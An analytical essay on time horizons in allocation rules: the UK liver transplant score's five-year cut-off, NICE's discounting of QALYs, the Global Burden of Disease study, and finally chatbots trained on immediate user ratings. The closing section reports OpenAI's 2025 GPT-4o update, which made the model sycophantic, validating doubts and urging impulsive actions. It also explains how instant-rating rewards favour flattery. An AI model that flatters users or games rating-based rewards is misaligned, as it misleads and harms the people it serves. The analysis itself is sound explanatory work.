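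| Cut-off | Maya's gain (years) | Tom's gain (years) | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | Tom |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 | Tom |
| 14 years | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| 20 years | 17 | 11 | Maya |
| None | 22 | 11 | Maya |

With a five-year limit, the score treats both patients as living for five years after a transplant, so it ranks them only by how soon they would die without one. Tom would die sooner, so he gets the liver, although Maya would gain twice as much life.

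Tom would still rank ahead of Maya if the cut-off were doubled to ten years. Between year 3 and year 12, each year added to the horizon gives both patients one more year, so Tom keeps his two-year lead. Maya starts to catch up only after year 12, when Tom would have died even with the transplant, and she passes him at year 14. With real patients the change would be more gradual, because some people like Tom die in year 6 and others in year 20. But a modest extension could still disappoint the patients who ask for it.

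### What the score does to real patients

In 2024, Attia, Webb and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* of how the formula treats patients of different ages. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, relies on that study. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease, and NLOS is the National Liver Offering Scheme, which uses the score.

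They took the ages and blood results of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between December 2002 and November 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers filled in the formula's other inputs with representative synthetic data, calculated everyone's score and compared two age groups:

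| Median | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score (days) | 706 | 1,317 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant (days) | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant (days) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |

UKELD is a British severity score based on blood tests, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the list. Two other severity scores, used in the US and parts of Europe, also showed no difference by age, so worse liver disease in the older patients did not explain the gap in the benefit score. Three-quarters of the older patients had benefit scores above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger ones had scores below 1,095. Some older patients could have scored high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger ones would have needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease.

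This modelling study drew its patients from a single unit. It shows how the formula ranks people, but not who received livers, which also depended on emergencies and local decisions.

### The cut-off and the waiting-list model

About 96 per cent of the older group's advantage comes from the waiting-list model, which predicts survival without a transplant. The two groups' median predictions differ by 598 days without a transplant and by 26 days with one. The percentage is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly.

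The cut-off accounts for more than 4 per cent, because it is a large part of why the predictions after transplant are so similar. Both medians are within about 250 days of the 1,826-day maximum, so the formula cannot reflect that one patient might live decades longer than another. If the cut-off were removed and every prediction for the first five years stayed the same, the typical younger patient would rank above the typical older one as long as the transplant gave her at least 611 more days (about 20 months) of life after year five than it gave him. That seems very likely if she is 30 and he is 65, but less certain if she is 49 and he is 60.

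Removing the cut-off would probably reverse the ranking. Correcting the waiting-list model could also close the gap, if younger and older patients turn out to survive equally long without a transplant. Because either change might be enough, it makes little sense to assign each problem a percentage of the blame.

Older people may well die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, because they are frailer and have other illnesses. But the waiting-list model predicts a threefold difference in survival, and the methods paper gives several reasons to be cautious about trusting it for a difference that large.

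Few people are still waiting after two years, so there is little evidence of what happens to them. To address this in its update, NHS Blood and Transplant consulted other registries and known data, and replaced the survival curve its own records produced with a simulated one. The older patients' median of 263 days falls well within the period with good data, but the younger patients' median of 861 days extends past it, so the prediction that holds younger patients back has the least evidence behind it.

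The model also has little data on how long the sickest patients would survive without a transplant. In the years it draws on, hospitals usually gave livers to these patients, who then left the waiting-list records just as their risk of dying was highest. Counting them only as survivors up to that point would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians applied a standard correction, giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but this left wide margins of error.

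Even the choice of reference year made a large difference. For patients without cancer, the original model put the risk of death or removal in 2009 at about a fifth of the risk in 2006, other things being equal, but it treated every new patient as if they had joined in 2006. The updated model uses the most recent group of years.

An error in the waiting-list model can exclude people whatever the time horizon. Narayanan and colleagues write that the original version predicted longer survival on the list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. The five-year cut-off was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The NHS revised the model in October 2022.

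The post-transplant model is also poor at telling apart people who will live longer from people who will die sooner. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the updated model scores about 0.60. Its predictions wouldn't vary much between patients even without the five-year limit, and a longer horizon would help younger patients mainly through their age, because the other inputs are weak predictors of who will do well.

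### The next liver

The main defence of the scheme is that fewer people die waiting, but outcomes have clearly improved in only some periods. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10 to 11 per cent of adults who joined the list in the years before the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the change and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. The score was introduced together with national sharing of livers, which may explain part of the improvement, and the pandemic disrupted transplants soon afterwards.

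A better argument for putting Tom first works even if all 25 of Maya's years count. Donor livers keep becoming available, and Maya has three years to get another offer while Tom has only one, so giving him this liver leaves a better chance of saving both.

This comparison assumes that a later transplant would still bring Maya's total to 25 years and Tom's to 12. If Tom gets the first liver, their combined expected years are 15 + 22p₃, where p₃ is the chance that Maya gets a liver within three years. If Maya gets the first, the total is 26 + 11p₁, where p₁ is the chance that Tom gets one within a year. If the chance of another liver is the same each year, treating Tom first gives more expected years in total when that chance is above about 29 per cent. At 60 per cent, the totals are 35.6 years with Tom first and 32.6 with Maya first.

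A 60 per cent chance is plausible, since between 59 and 74 per cent of adults who joined the list after 2018 had a transplant within twelve months, depending on the year. Ranking patients for each liver separately by the years they would gain over their lifetime could therefore reduce the total years lived. People like Tom would also have little hope of a transplant, however close to death they were, whenever younger patients were waiting.

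But the argument depends on Maya getting the next liver. If another patient like Tom has joined the list by then, he will outrank her too. Her score rises only as she gets worse. Once she has six months left, a transplant would gain her 4.5 years within the five-year limit, more than the 4 years it would gain someone with a year to live. She will probably get a liver only when she is very ill, which fits the finding that many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Late transplants may also go less well than the calculation assumes.

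The score leaves out what patients suffer while they wait. One patient, aged 39 at transplant, told PSC Support that they had waited more than three years and by the second year were too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. Another, who was 27, had planned how to die by suicide if life on the list got any worse. A longer cut-off would not count this suffering, because it happens before the transplant.

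Some critics have overstated the effect on younger patients. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. The NHS replied, in a statement that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, which disproves the claim. The statement also lists 285 liver transplants in that age group by other routes, about two-thirds of the total, though some of these would have been emergencies under any system. These figures don't show whether the score treats younger patients fairly, because that depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

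### Five years of data

The effect was foreseeable. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in its official feedback that a five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. It also pointed out that children and small adults had national priority for small livers, while young adults had to compete with everyone else, and that long waits interrupt careers and families.

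The developers chose five years because five-year data were readily available and longer follow-up was not, which made it a reasonable limit at the time. They took their post-transplant data from the national registry in July 2014, for operations from 2006 to 2012, so the earliest recipients could have about eight years of follow-up and the latest only eighteen months.

The lack of long-term data was less of a constraint by the time of the update. The new data, drawn in April 2021, covered operations from 2006 to 2016, so the earliest recipients could have fifteen years of follow-up, and everyone who had the operation before April 2011 could have ten. Statistical methods for survival data can combine long and short records. The NHS nevertheless kept the five-year limit. In 2025, the patient groups asked for more emphasis on life years beyond five, because more data now exist.

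The same problem will arise in any system whose time horizon depends on what can be measured. Evidence of a thirty-year benefit takes thirty years to collect, so the people who benefit latest always have the least data, and waiting for complete records would mean ignoring them indefinitely.

The obvious alternative is to extrapolate the survival curve past the end of the records, for example by assuming that people who survive the first decade then face some multiple of the ordinary death rate for their age. But the longest records come from patients treated with older methods, and small errors in the assumed death rate add up over decades. In the example, Maya moves ahead of Tom only if the cut-off is longer than fourteen years, so the ranking would depend heavily on the part of the curve that nobody has observed, and Tom could die because of a wrong assumption about it.

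The score's short horizon would be easier to defend if someone had tested its results over a longer one, as Jiang and colleagues did with their short-horizon planners. The liver scheme's simulations did not include such a test.

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in the original simulations, ranking by benefit did better at reducing deaths on the list and increasing life years across the population than ranking by need, ranking by expected survival after transplant, or the existing system. For the later update, NHS Blood and Transplant ran fourteen simulations of a year's allocation, with 1,194 patient registrations and 559 donors, and judged them partly by total life years. But the life years after a transplant came from the same model that the score uses, which stops at five years. A recipient who went on to live for thirty years would have added five at most,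 so a scheme could do very well on this measure even if it passed over young patients.

The simulations also used the waiting-list model to estimate when patients who had received a liver in reality would have died if the simulated rules had not given them one. An error in that model could therefore affect both the ranking and the test of the ranking. Comparing the score with the recorded ten-year survival of past recipients would avoid at least the first problem and would not require changing how anyone gets a liver.

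American lung allocation has a similar limit. From 2005, the US ranked lung patients by the days they could expect to live in the next year with and without a transplant, and gave double weight to the days without one. In March 2023, a new score extended the period after transplant to five years and kept the waiting-list period at one. On its own, the longer period should lower older candidates' scores, since more of them die between the first and fifth years. But the new score also gave survival after transplant the same weight as urgency, and added points for childhood, height and blood group, so any shift in recipients' ages since 2023 can't be attributed to the longer period alone. Five years is also still too short to count most of the extra years a 30-year-old might gain.

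### The 2025 review

After complaints from patients and clinicians, the NHS reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response of 29 September to a late draft of the review, describes several of the recommendations. The draft recommended that age no longer be used as an unadjusted variable, and it linked the long waits of PSC patients, many of whom fall ill in their twenties or thirties, to the weight the score gives to age. It proposed a needs-based score that would include quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool that would let people calculate the scores themselves.

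A score based purely on need would have a horizon even shorter than five years, because it would not count life after the transplant at all. It could still help younger patients. The Edinburgh patients had equally severe liver disease at all ages, so a score based on severity would rank a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same blood results equally, whereas the present score usually puts the older patient well ahead. If the new score also counted unbearable symptoms, some younger patients could move up before they were close to death. But if need meant expected survival without a transplant, Tom would still come before Maya.

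Whether a new score works this way depends on details such as how it adjusts for age. At the end of 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the newsletter of the NHS organ transplant directorate, that the committee had finished its review. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2024 study on age, and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Patients are concerned about how quickly changes will be made. According to the draft, some adjustments already agreed for the existing scheme had not been made after more than five years. PSC Support wants hospitals to keep allocating livers from circulatory-death donors locally until a new system has proved fair. Some of its members have been able to get around the score through this local discretion.

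## Discounting future health in QALYs

The liver score counts every day of the first five years equally and ignores everything after that. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether new treatments are worth their cost to the NHS in England, counts a treatment's benefits for as long as they last but gives each year less weight than the year before. By its method, and assuming full health, Maya's 22 extra years would count as 13.7 and Tom's 11 as 8.7, so Maya would come first.

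### Building a QALY total

NICE wants the NHS to get as many quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, as it can from a fixed budget. To calculate them, an analyst lists the states of health a patient is likely to pass through, gives each one a score, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death, and multiplies each score by the time spent in that state. For adults, NICE prefers scores from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire in which patients report their own mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The score for each state depends on how bad a sample of the UK public judges it to be.

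If q₁ is the score in the first year, q₂ the score in the second, and so on, the discounted total at an annual rate r is

QALYs = q₁/(1 + r) + q₂/(1 + r)² + q₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a drug raises someone's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years without changing how long they live. The gain is 0.2 a year, or 2 QALYs before discounting. Discounted at NICE's standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year, the gain is 1.66 QALYs. The analyst discounts the costs at the same rate, then divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs. In its standard appraisals, NICE values a QALY at £25,000 to £35,000, so it will usually reject a treatment that costs much more than that per extra QALY.

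NICE's manual requires a time horizon "long enough to reflect all important differences" between the treatments. If the treatments differ in how long patients survive, or have lifelong benefits, the horizon has to be a lifetime. Few trials last that long, so analysts extrapolate. NICE asks for several scenarios, including one in which the treatment has no further effect once the patient stops using it.

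The next table shows how much a given amount of full health counts at different discount rates, assuming each year's benefit arrives at the end of the year.

| Benefit | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years, starting now | 60 | 39.4 | 27.7 | 24.9 |
| 10 years, starting now | 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Ratio of 60 years to 10 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 years, starting in 40 years | 20 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
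| One QALY, 40 years from now | 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, sixty years in full health count for only three times as much as ten. An endless life in full health would count as 28.6 QALYs, and sixty years give 87 per cent of that maximum.

### Paying now for health later

Discounting makes one-time gene therapies look less cost-effective because the NHS pays at once for a benefit spread over a lifetime. If a therapy costs £1 million and gives sixty years of full health to a child who would otherwise die, the cost per QALY is about £40,100 at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £36,100 at 3 per cent and £25,400 at 1.5 per cent. The choice of rate alone could therefore determine whether NICE recommends the therapy.

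Suppose a daily drug does the same for the child and costs £16,667 a year, which also comes to £1 million over sixty years. It costs £16,667 per QALY at every discount rate, because discounting shrinks each year's cost and health gain by the same proportion. Discounting therefore disadvantages treatments whose costs come long before their benefits, rather than lasting benefits as such. A company could remove much of this disadvantage by letting the NHS pay in instalments for as long as the therapy works. NICE also multiplies QALYs by up to 1.7 for the most severe conditions, and the full multiplier would lower the therapy's cost per QALY from £40,100 to about £23,600.

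Vaccines often help different people in the future from those the same money could help now. Suppose £150,000 could pay for an operation that gives a 50-year-old twenty more years of full health. The same money could vaccinate 1,000 ten-year-olds against a cancer that would otherwise kill one of them at fifty, giving that person twenty more years of full health too. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the operation produces 14.2 QALYs and the vaccine 3.6, so the vaccine would have to save about four of the children to match one operation. The vaccine's cost per QALY is £41,800 at 3.5 per cent, £32,900 at 3 per cent and £15,800 at 1.5 per cent. A separate committee advises the UK government on vaccines, but it uses similar methods.

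Today's committee gives a quarter of full weight to preventing the cancer that child would otherwise have at fifty, while a committee following the same rules forty years from now would give full weight to an operation for her. NICE generally counts an extra QALY the same whoever receives it, with some specific exceptions, but this principle doesn't protect people whose benefits come long after the spending.

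Prevention can also harm a person now to benefit her later. For example, a pill's side effects might lower a woman's health score by 0.05 in each of the next twenty years, but the pill might then give her two extra years of full health, in years 31 and 32. Without discounting, she gains one QALY. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent she gains 0.39, and at 3.5 per cent she loses 0.03, so at that rate the pill counts as slightly harmful even if it is free.

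A lower discount rate also harms some patients, because the money for late benefits comes out of their care. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000. At that cost, spending £1 million on the gene therapy would deprive other patients of about 77 QALYs, more than the child would gain even with no discounting. If the cost has since risen to £20,000, the loss would be 50 QALYs. The therapy would then gain more QALYs than it displaced only at a discount rate below about 0.6 per cent, assuming that most of the lost QALYs would have come soon. Unlike the child, the patients who lose out are hard to identify, so they are easy to leave out of an argument about short-sightedness.

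### The 1.5 per cent exception

NICE lets a committee consider a discount rate of 1.5 per cent for both costs and health if three conditions hold. The patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or near-full health, and the benefits are likely to last for a very long time. The committee must also find the long-term benefits highly plausible and be satisfied that either the economic model or a commercial deal accounts for money the NHS couldn't get back.

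The exception began with mifamurtide, a drug for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young people. NICE already asked analysts to test other discount rates, but it didn't indicate in its guide what would justify using one. Its board issued a clarification in 2011.

Few treatments have qualified for the 1.5% rate. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* identified 14 relevant appraisals, of which four met the criteria. Most of these four were for very rare diseases or for children, with strong evidence of lasting benefit. Committees refused the lower rate in the others for reasons that included limited long-term evidence and damage that the treatment could not reverse. NICE still recommended 93 per cent of the treatments, so refusing the lower rate rarely led to rejecting the treatment.

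The condition about near-full health treats disabled people harshly. Critics of QALYs have long objected that saving the life of someone with a permanent disability counts for less, because each year gained has a lower score. If the score is 0.6, sixty years of life count for 60 per cent as much as they would in full health, and any discount rate applied to both leaves that ratio unchanged. But a therapy that restores full health can qualify for the 1.5 per cent rate, while one that leaves a patient at 0.6 cannot. Sixty years in full health then total 39.4 QALYs and sixty years at 0.6 total 15.0, which is only 38 per cent as much. There is a case for requiring good evidence before counting distant benefits more heavily, but a much weaker one for making a year of life in 2066 lose more of its value through delay because the person living it has a disability.

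During its last major review of methods, NICE considered using a discount rate of 1.5 per cent for everything. NICE stated in its consultation that there was an evidence-based case for the change, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. Citeline's *Last Chance To Influence Changes To NICE Methods & Processes In England* reported that NICE would not make the change immediately and that companies selling gene therapies might be disappointed but not surprised. A later answer on Parallel Parliament confirms that NICE kept 3.5 per cent and the exception in 2022.

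This caution is defensible, because the discount rate and the price limit together determine which treatments pass. If NICE cut the rate to 1.5 per cent and still accepted prices of up to £35,000 per QALY, many more treatments would pass, and the NHS would have to cut other care to fund them. *Changes to NICE regulations* reports that when the government consulted on giving ministers a power to direct NICE over its price limit, several respondents wanted the power to cover the discount rate as well, but 40 per cent of the written responses raised concerns about political interference.

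### Where the 3.5 per cent comes from

The UK Treasury's Green Book, which tells civil servants how to appraise public spending, used the same 3.5 per cent from 2003 until October 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a review the Treasury commissioned, set out the formula behind it:

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is pure time preference, which the Treasury put at 0.5 per cent, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person, which was 2 per cent. μ, which the Treasury set at 1, describes how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. L, at 1 per cent, was an allowance for catastrophe. Over forty years, pure time preference alone would reduce a benefit to 0.82 of its value, the catastrophe allowance alone to 0.67, and growth alone to 0.45. Multiplying the three gives the 0.25 in the table. Growth accounts for most of the reduction, but it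 fits health least well.

In October 2026, the Treasury cut its main discount rate to 3 per cent. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to reconsider the rate every five years (University of York, 2026). The new rate falls to 2.5 per cent after year 30 and 2.25 per cent after year 75, according to *greenbook*, a software package for these calculations (Coverdale, 2026). The Treasury also withdrew the separate 1.5 per cent rate it had allowed for health.

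NICE's 3.5 per cent rate predates this change and may not follow it automatically, because the basis for NICE's rate is unclear, as York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* points out. If NICE moved to 3 per cent and changed nothing else, the cost of the vaccine in the example would fall below £35,000 per QALY, while the cost of the gene therapy would stay just above it.

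### Consistency with costs

Milton Weinstein and William Stason gave an influential argument in 1977 for discounting health at the same rate as money. A health service can buy health now or later, and money it saves can earn a return. If the price of a QALY stays the same, buying one in forty years therefore takes less of today's money than buying one now. The future QALY is cheaper by exactly the discount on money, so consistency requires giving it the same discount.

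In the vaccine example, £150,000 invested at 3.5 per cent above inflation would grow to £594,000 in forty years, enough for almost four operations at today's price. Vaccinating the children would then save three fewer lives than investing the money. This argument would be strong if the NHS could invest this year's unspent budget until 2066, but it can't, and the money would go on other care this year. The assumed return is also high. Freeman and Groom report that 40-year government bonds yielded 2 per cent above inflation in June 2026, which would turn £150,000 into about £331,000, enough for two operations.

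The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in 1992. Because investments earn a return, it takes less money today to help someone later, but that doesn't make that person's death less bad. An analyst can account for the return by discounting the money without discounting the health.

Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin had shown in 1983 that that solution can favour postponing a programme forever. Suppose a programme costs 100 units and produces 10 QALYs, or 10 units per QALY. If it is delayed by twenty years and only the costs are discounted, at 3.5 per cent a year, the cost falls to 50.3 units, or about 5 per QALY, and the programme looks twice as good. After a forty-year delay it looks four times as good. Since another year's delay always improves the ratio, the programme never starts, like the fund that grew by one unit per step and never paid anyone.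 If health is discounted at the same rate as costs, the ratio stays at 10 units per QALY whatever the start date, so waiting has no advantage.

The paradox shows that a planner who can choose when a programme starts shouldn't discount costs while leaving health undiscounted. NICE rarely has that choice, because its committees decide whether to fund treatments for patients who are ill now, most of whom could not wait twenty years. A postponed programme would help different people, but the calculation counts them as replacements for the original patients. So the paradox is a good reason to distrust a rule that compares start dates, but a weaker reason to give a vaccinated child's later life a quarter of its undiscounted weight.

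### The growing value of health

Growth reduces the value of future money because an extra pound means less to a richer person. But a richer person has no obvious reason to care less about an extra year of healthy life, and may well pay more for it. The Treasury therefore had a separate discount rate for health, which left out the 2 per cent for growth and so was 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5.

The economists Hugh Gravelle and Dave Smith worked out the consequences in 2001. If the money value of a QALY grows at a rate v each year and costs are discounted at r, the rate for counting future QALYs should be

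r_h = (1 + r)/(1 + v) − 1

With r at 3.5 per cent and v at 2 per cent, r_h is about 1.5 per cent. An analyst can get nearly the same answer by raising the money value of a QALY by 2 per cent a year and discounting that value at 3.5 per cent. A QALY forty years away is then worth 0.56 of a present one, against 0.55 with a flat rate of 1.5 per cent. The analyst shouldn't ignore the growth and still discount health at 3.5 per cent, because that undervalues late benefits. Belgium and the Netherlands use a lower rate for health than for costs.

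Separate rates of this kind do not lead to endless delay. Suppose that in Keeler and Cretin's example a QALY is worth 20 units today and its value grows by 2 per cent a year. If costs are discounted at 3.5 per cent, the programme's net benefit is highest after a delay of about eight years, and even then it is only 2 per cent higher than if the programme started at once.

The withdrawal of the Treasury's health rate therefore needn't hurt people who benefit late. Freeman and Groom recommended converting health into money in each year and then discounting it like everything else. They note that if the value of health grows at 2 per cent a year, the results don't differ materially from the old practice, though they wanted more research on how fast it grows. Under the new rates, the weight on a QALY forty years away falls from about 0.55 to 0.32 if analysts leave out the growth, and rises to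 0.71 if they include growth of 2 per cent. Including growth roughly doubles the weight given to the vaccinated child's later health, which someone looking only at the discount rate would miss.

This is hard to apply to NICE, which for about two decades valued a QALY at £20,000 to £30,000 without adjusting for inflation. The rise to £25,000 to £35,000 has not made up for that inflation. By this measure, the value of health has been falling, so Gravelle and Smith's formula would give a higher discount rate for health than for costs. Their supporters can reply that NICE's limit reflects what the NHS can afford, not what health is worth. Which measure is right depends on NICE's task. If NICE has to get the most health from a fixed budget, as its manual suggests, what matters is how the NHS's cost of producing a QALY will change. People's growing willingness to pay for health then matters only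 if it leads to larger budgets.

### Benefits that may never arrive

If the Treasury's allowance for catastrophe of 1 per cent a year is read as a probability, there is a one in three chance that a benefit due in forty years never arrives. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1 per cent a year for the risk of human extinction, which implies a chance of about 4 per cent over the same period. The Treasury's figure is so much higher because, as Freeman and Groom found, it combined existential risk with the risk of a person's death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts.

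A QALY model should already include the risk of death, since the analyst multiplies each future year's score by the chance that the patient will be alive. Discounting for that risk as well counts the same deaths twice. Obsolescence matters for the vaccine, because doctors may be able to cure the cancer by the time the children are fifty. It matters much less for the gene therapy, because a cure discovered in 2050 would not help a child who died in 2027. Freeman and Groom recommended leaving individual deaths out of the discount rate and putting obsolescence into the forecast of benefits, where analysts can treat each case separately.

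They kept the 1 per cent, but for a different reason. Many public projects pay off most when the country is prosperous and an extra benefit is worth less. Pandemic preparedness pays off in a disaster, and they recommended a starting rate of 1.5 per cent for projects like that. Most treatments probably fall between the two. The benefit of giving a sick child sixty years of life doesn't depend much on the state of the economy, so the reason for applying the full 1 per cent to it seems weak.

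### Impatience about one's own life and other people's

People often prefer good things sooner, and a public body might reasonably respect that, but it is less clear that people feel this way about health. In the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, Matthew Taylor justifies discounting by people's common wish to have good experiences early and put off bad ones. Hayden Holmes replies that health can't be saved or traded like money, and that many people would accept slightly worse health today to be healthier later in life.

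Holmes suggests asking people to choose between whole lives, such as ten years at a score of 0.8, or five years at 1 followed by five at 0.3. This is a better kind of question, but we would learn little about moderate impatience from these particular numbers. The first life is worth more at any discount rate below about 20 per cent, so people who discount at NICE's rate would choose it, and so would people who don't discount at all. Changing the 0.3 to 0.6 would make the question more informative, because the totals would be equal without discounting and even a low discount rate would favour the second life.

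Suppose surveys showed that the average person discounts her own future health at 3.5 per cent. This would be useful evidence in the case of the woman offered the preventive pill. She would both suffer the side effects and live the extra years, so if she would rather feel well now, a doctor has good reason to respect her choice. But the average rate could be wrong for her, so it would be better to ask her.

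People's impatience about their own health would not help to choose between the 50-year-old who needs an operation and the ten-year-old who could have the vaccine. The older patient may be willing to give up some of his own later years for a better life now, but that gives him no claim on the child's later years. Even if the child would also give up later health for earlier health, spending the money on his operation gives her no earlier health in exchange. And if she gets cancer at fifty, it will be no less bad for her because discounting counted it as a quarter of an illness.

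Defenders can answer that a government should follow its citizens' preferences, including those about public spending. That changes the argument, because a citizen who votes to put present patients first is judging how other people should be treated, not reporting how she feels about her own old age. She may have good reasons, such as a duty to people already in pain, but she has to give them. Card and Smith describe John Rawls's test of fairness, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. Someone who could be either the patient or the child would have little reason to accept the factor of four, once the forecasts allowed for risk.

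Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that our connections to our distant future selves can be so weak that great imprudence is morally wrong, much like harming someone else. If he is right, a person's neglect of her own old age is open to moral criticism and is a poor model for treating other people.

### The case against pure time preference

Frank Ramsey, whose work on saving underlies the Treasury's formula, rejected pure time preference in 1928. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Parfit and Cowen later compared distance in time with distance in space. Faraway people may be harder to help, and our information about them may be worse, but nobody proposes to discount their deaths by some percentage per mile. Any real reason for giving distant people less weight should be included separately in the calculation.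 Parfit also pointed out that at a constant discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

The main reply is that giving every future person equal weight could demand enormous sacrifices from people alive now. If far more people will live in the future than are alive today, a small lasting gain could justify almost any loss to the present generation. Parfit and Cowen accept that there may be a limit to what anyone can demand of the present generation. But they think a discount rate is the wrong way to express it, because the limit concerns how much people have to give up, not how much a later death matters. This seems right, although a health service still needs some rule for the limit, and Parfit and Cowen don't supply a number. Treating all generations equally also faces formal limits when the future has no end.

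For NICE, this argument matters less in practice than its moral importance suggests. Pure time preference makes up only 0.5 of the 3.5 percentage points in the Treasury's old formula. Removing it would raise the weight of a QALY forty years away from 0.25 to 0.31, while removing the growth term instead would raise it to 0.55. Freeman and Groom kept the 0.5 per cent based on the best available evidence and expert opinion, but acknowledged that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. For projects that span generations, they recommended publishing the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately. NICE could easily do the same for vaccines and gene therapies.

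### Why the Global Burden of Disease study stopped discounting

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, measured in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. An early death adds the years the person could otherwise have expected, and an illness adds the years spent with it, multiplied by its severity. From the 1990s, the study discounted future years at 3 per cent. It also applied age weights, on the grounds that other people depend most on young adults. A year lived at age 25 counted as about 1.5, and a year at 5 or 70 as 0.7.

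Christopher Murray, who led the study, defended discounting by arguing that without it, eradicating a disease would always take priority over treating people who are ill today. Eradication prevents deaths in every later generation, so its undiscounted benefits are infinite. Discounting for a small risk of extinction would make the total finite but still large. At 0.1 per cent a year, saving one QALY every year for ever counts as 1,000 QALYs, compared with 28.6 at 3.5 per cent.

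Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected in 1997 that a measure of ill health shouldn't depend on when the illness happens or how useful the sick person is to others. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped discounting and age weighting in its 2010 edition, published in 2012, after its researchers consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists. The researchers now wanted the DALY to describe how much health people lose, not how much society values it.

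The arguments about costs and delay don't apply for that purpose, since counting lost health involves no spending and no choice of when to start. Murray's argument about eradication also concerns which programmes to fund. The change mattered most for the young. In the 2010 edition, a baby's death counts as 86 lost years, 4.3 times as much as the death of someone with twenty years left. With a 3 per cent discount rate, even without age weights, it would count as about 31 years, only twice as much as the other death. Economists who use DALYs to compare health programmes still often discount them at 3 per cent, so the same baby's death can count as 86 years in a global estimate of disease burden and as 31 when a ministry decides what to fund.

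## Chatbots trained on immediate user ratings

When developers train a chatbot on ratings that users give right after a reply, the objective gives no weight to anything that happens after the rating, whereas NICE's method gives some weight even to a benefit forty years away.

### How a rating becomes a reward

The usual method, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, summarise, works roughly like this:

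1. People read a reply and rate it at once, either by choosing the better of two replies or by giving a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The developer trains a preference model, a second network that predicts those ratings. With pairs of replies, it usually learns a score s for each reply, such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). A lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance.
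3. The chatbot writes replies to new prompts, and each reply's score becomes its reward.
4. The training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the episode ends.

Suppose Ann asks a chatbot whether to send her manager an angry email. One reply praises her courage and drafts the email, which leaves her 2 units better off tonight but 5 units worse off next week. Another reply suggests waiting until morning, which leaves her 1 unit better off tonight and 3 units better off next week. The second reply is better by 7 units in total, but training on immediate ratings favours the first because it counts only tonight's benefit.

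The objective therefore serves Ann's interests at the moment she rates the reply. It leaves out her manager because nobody asks him for a rating, and a longer horizon would not change that.

Ann's expectations about next week can still affect her rating. If she suspects that the email will go badly, she may give the first reply a thumbs-down. But the reply also influences what she expects, so training can reward a chatbot for making her too optimistic. When she rates the reply, she is also unlikely to notice a false belief or a growing dependence on the chatbot.

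### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

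A small change in weights can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. If the primary signal scores the candid reply 1 point higher and user ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher, the candid reply wins when ratings have 20 per cent of the weight and loses when they have 30 per cent. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

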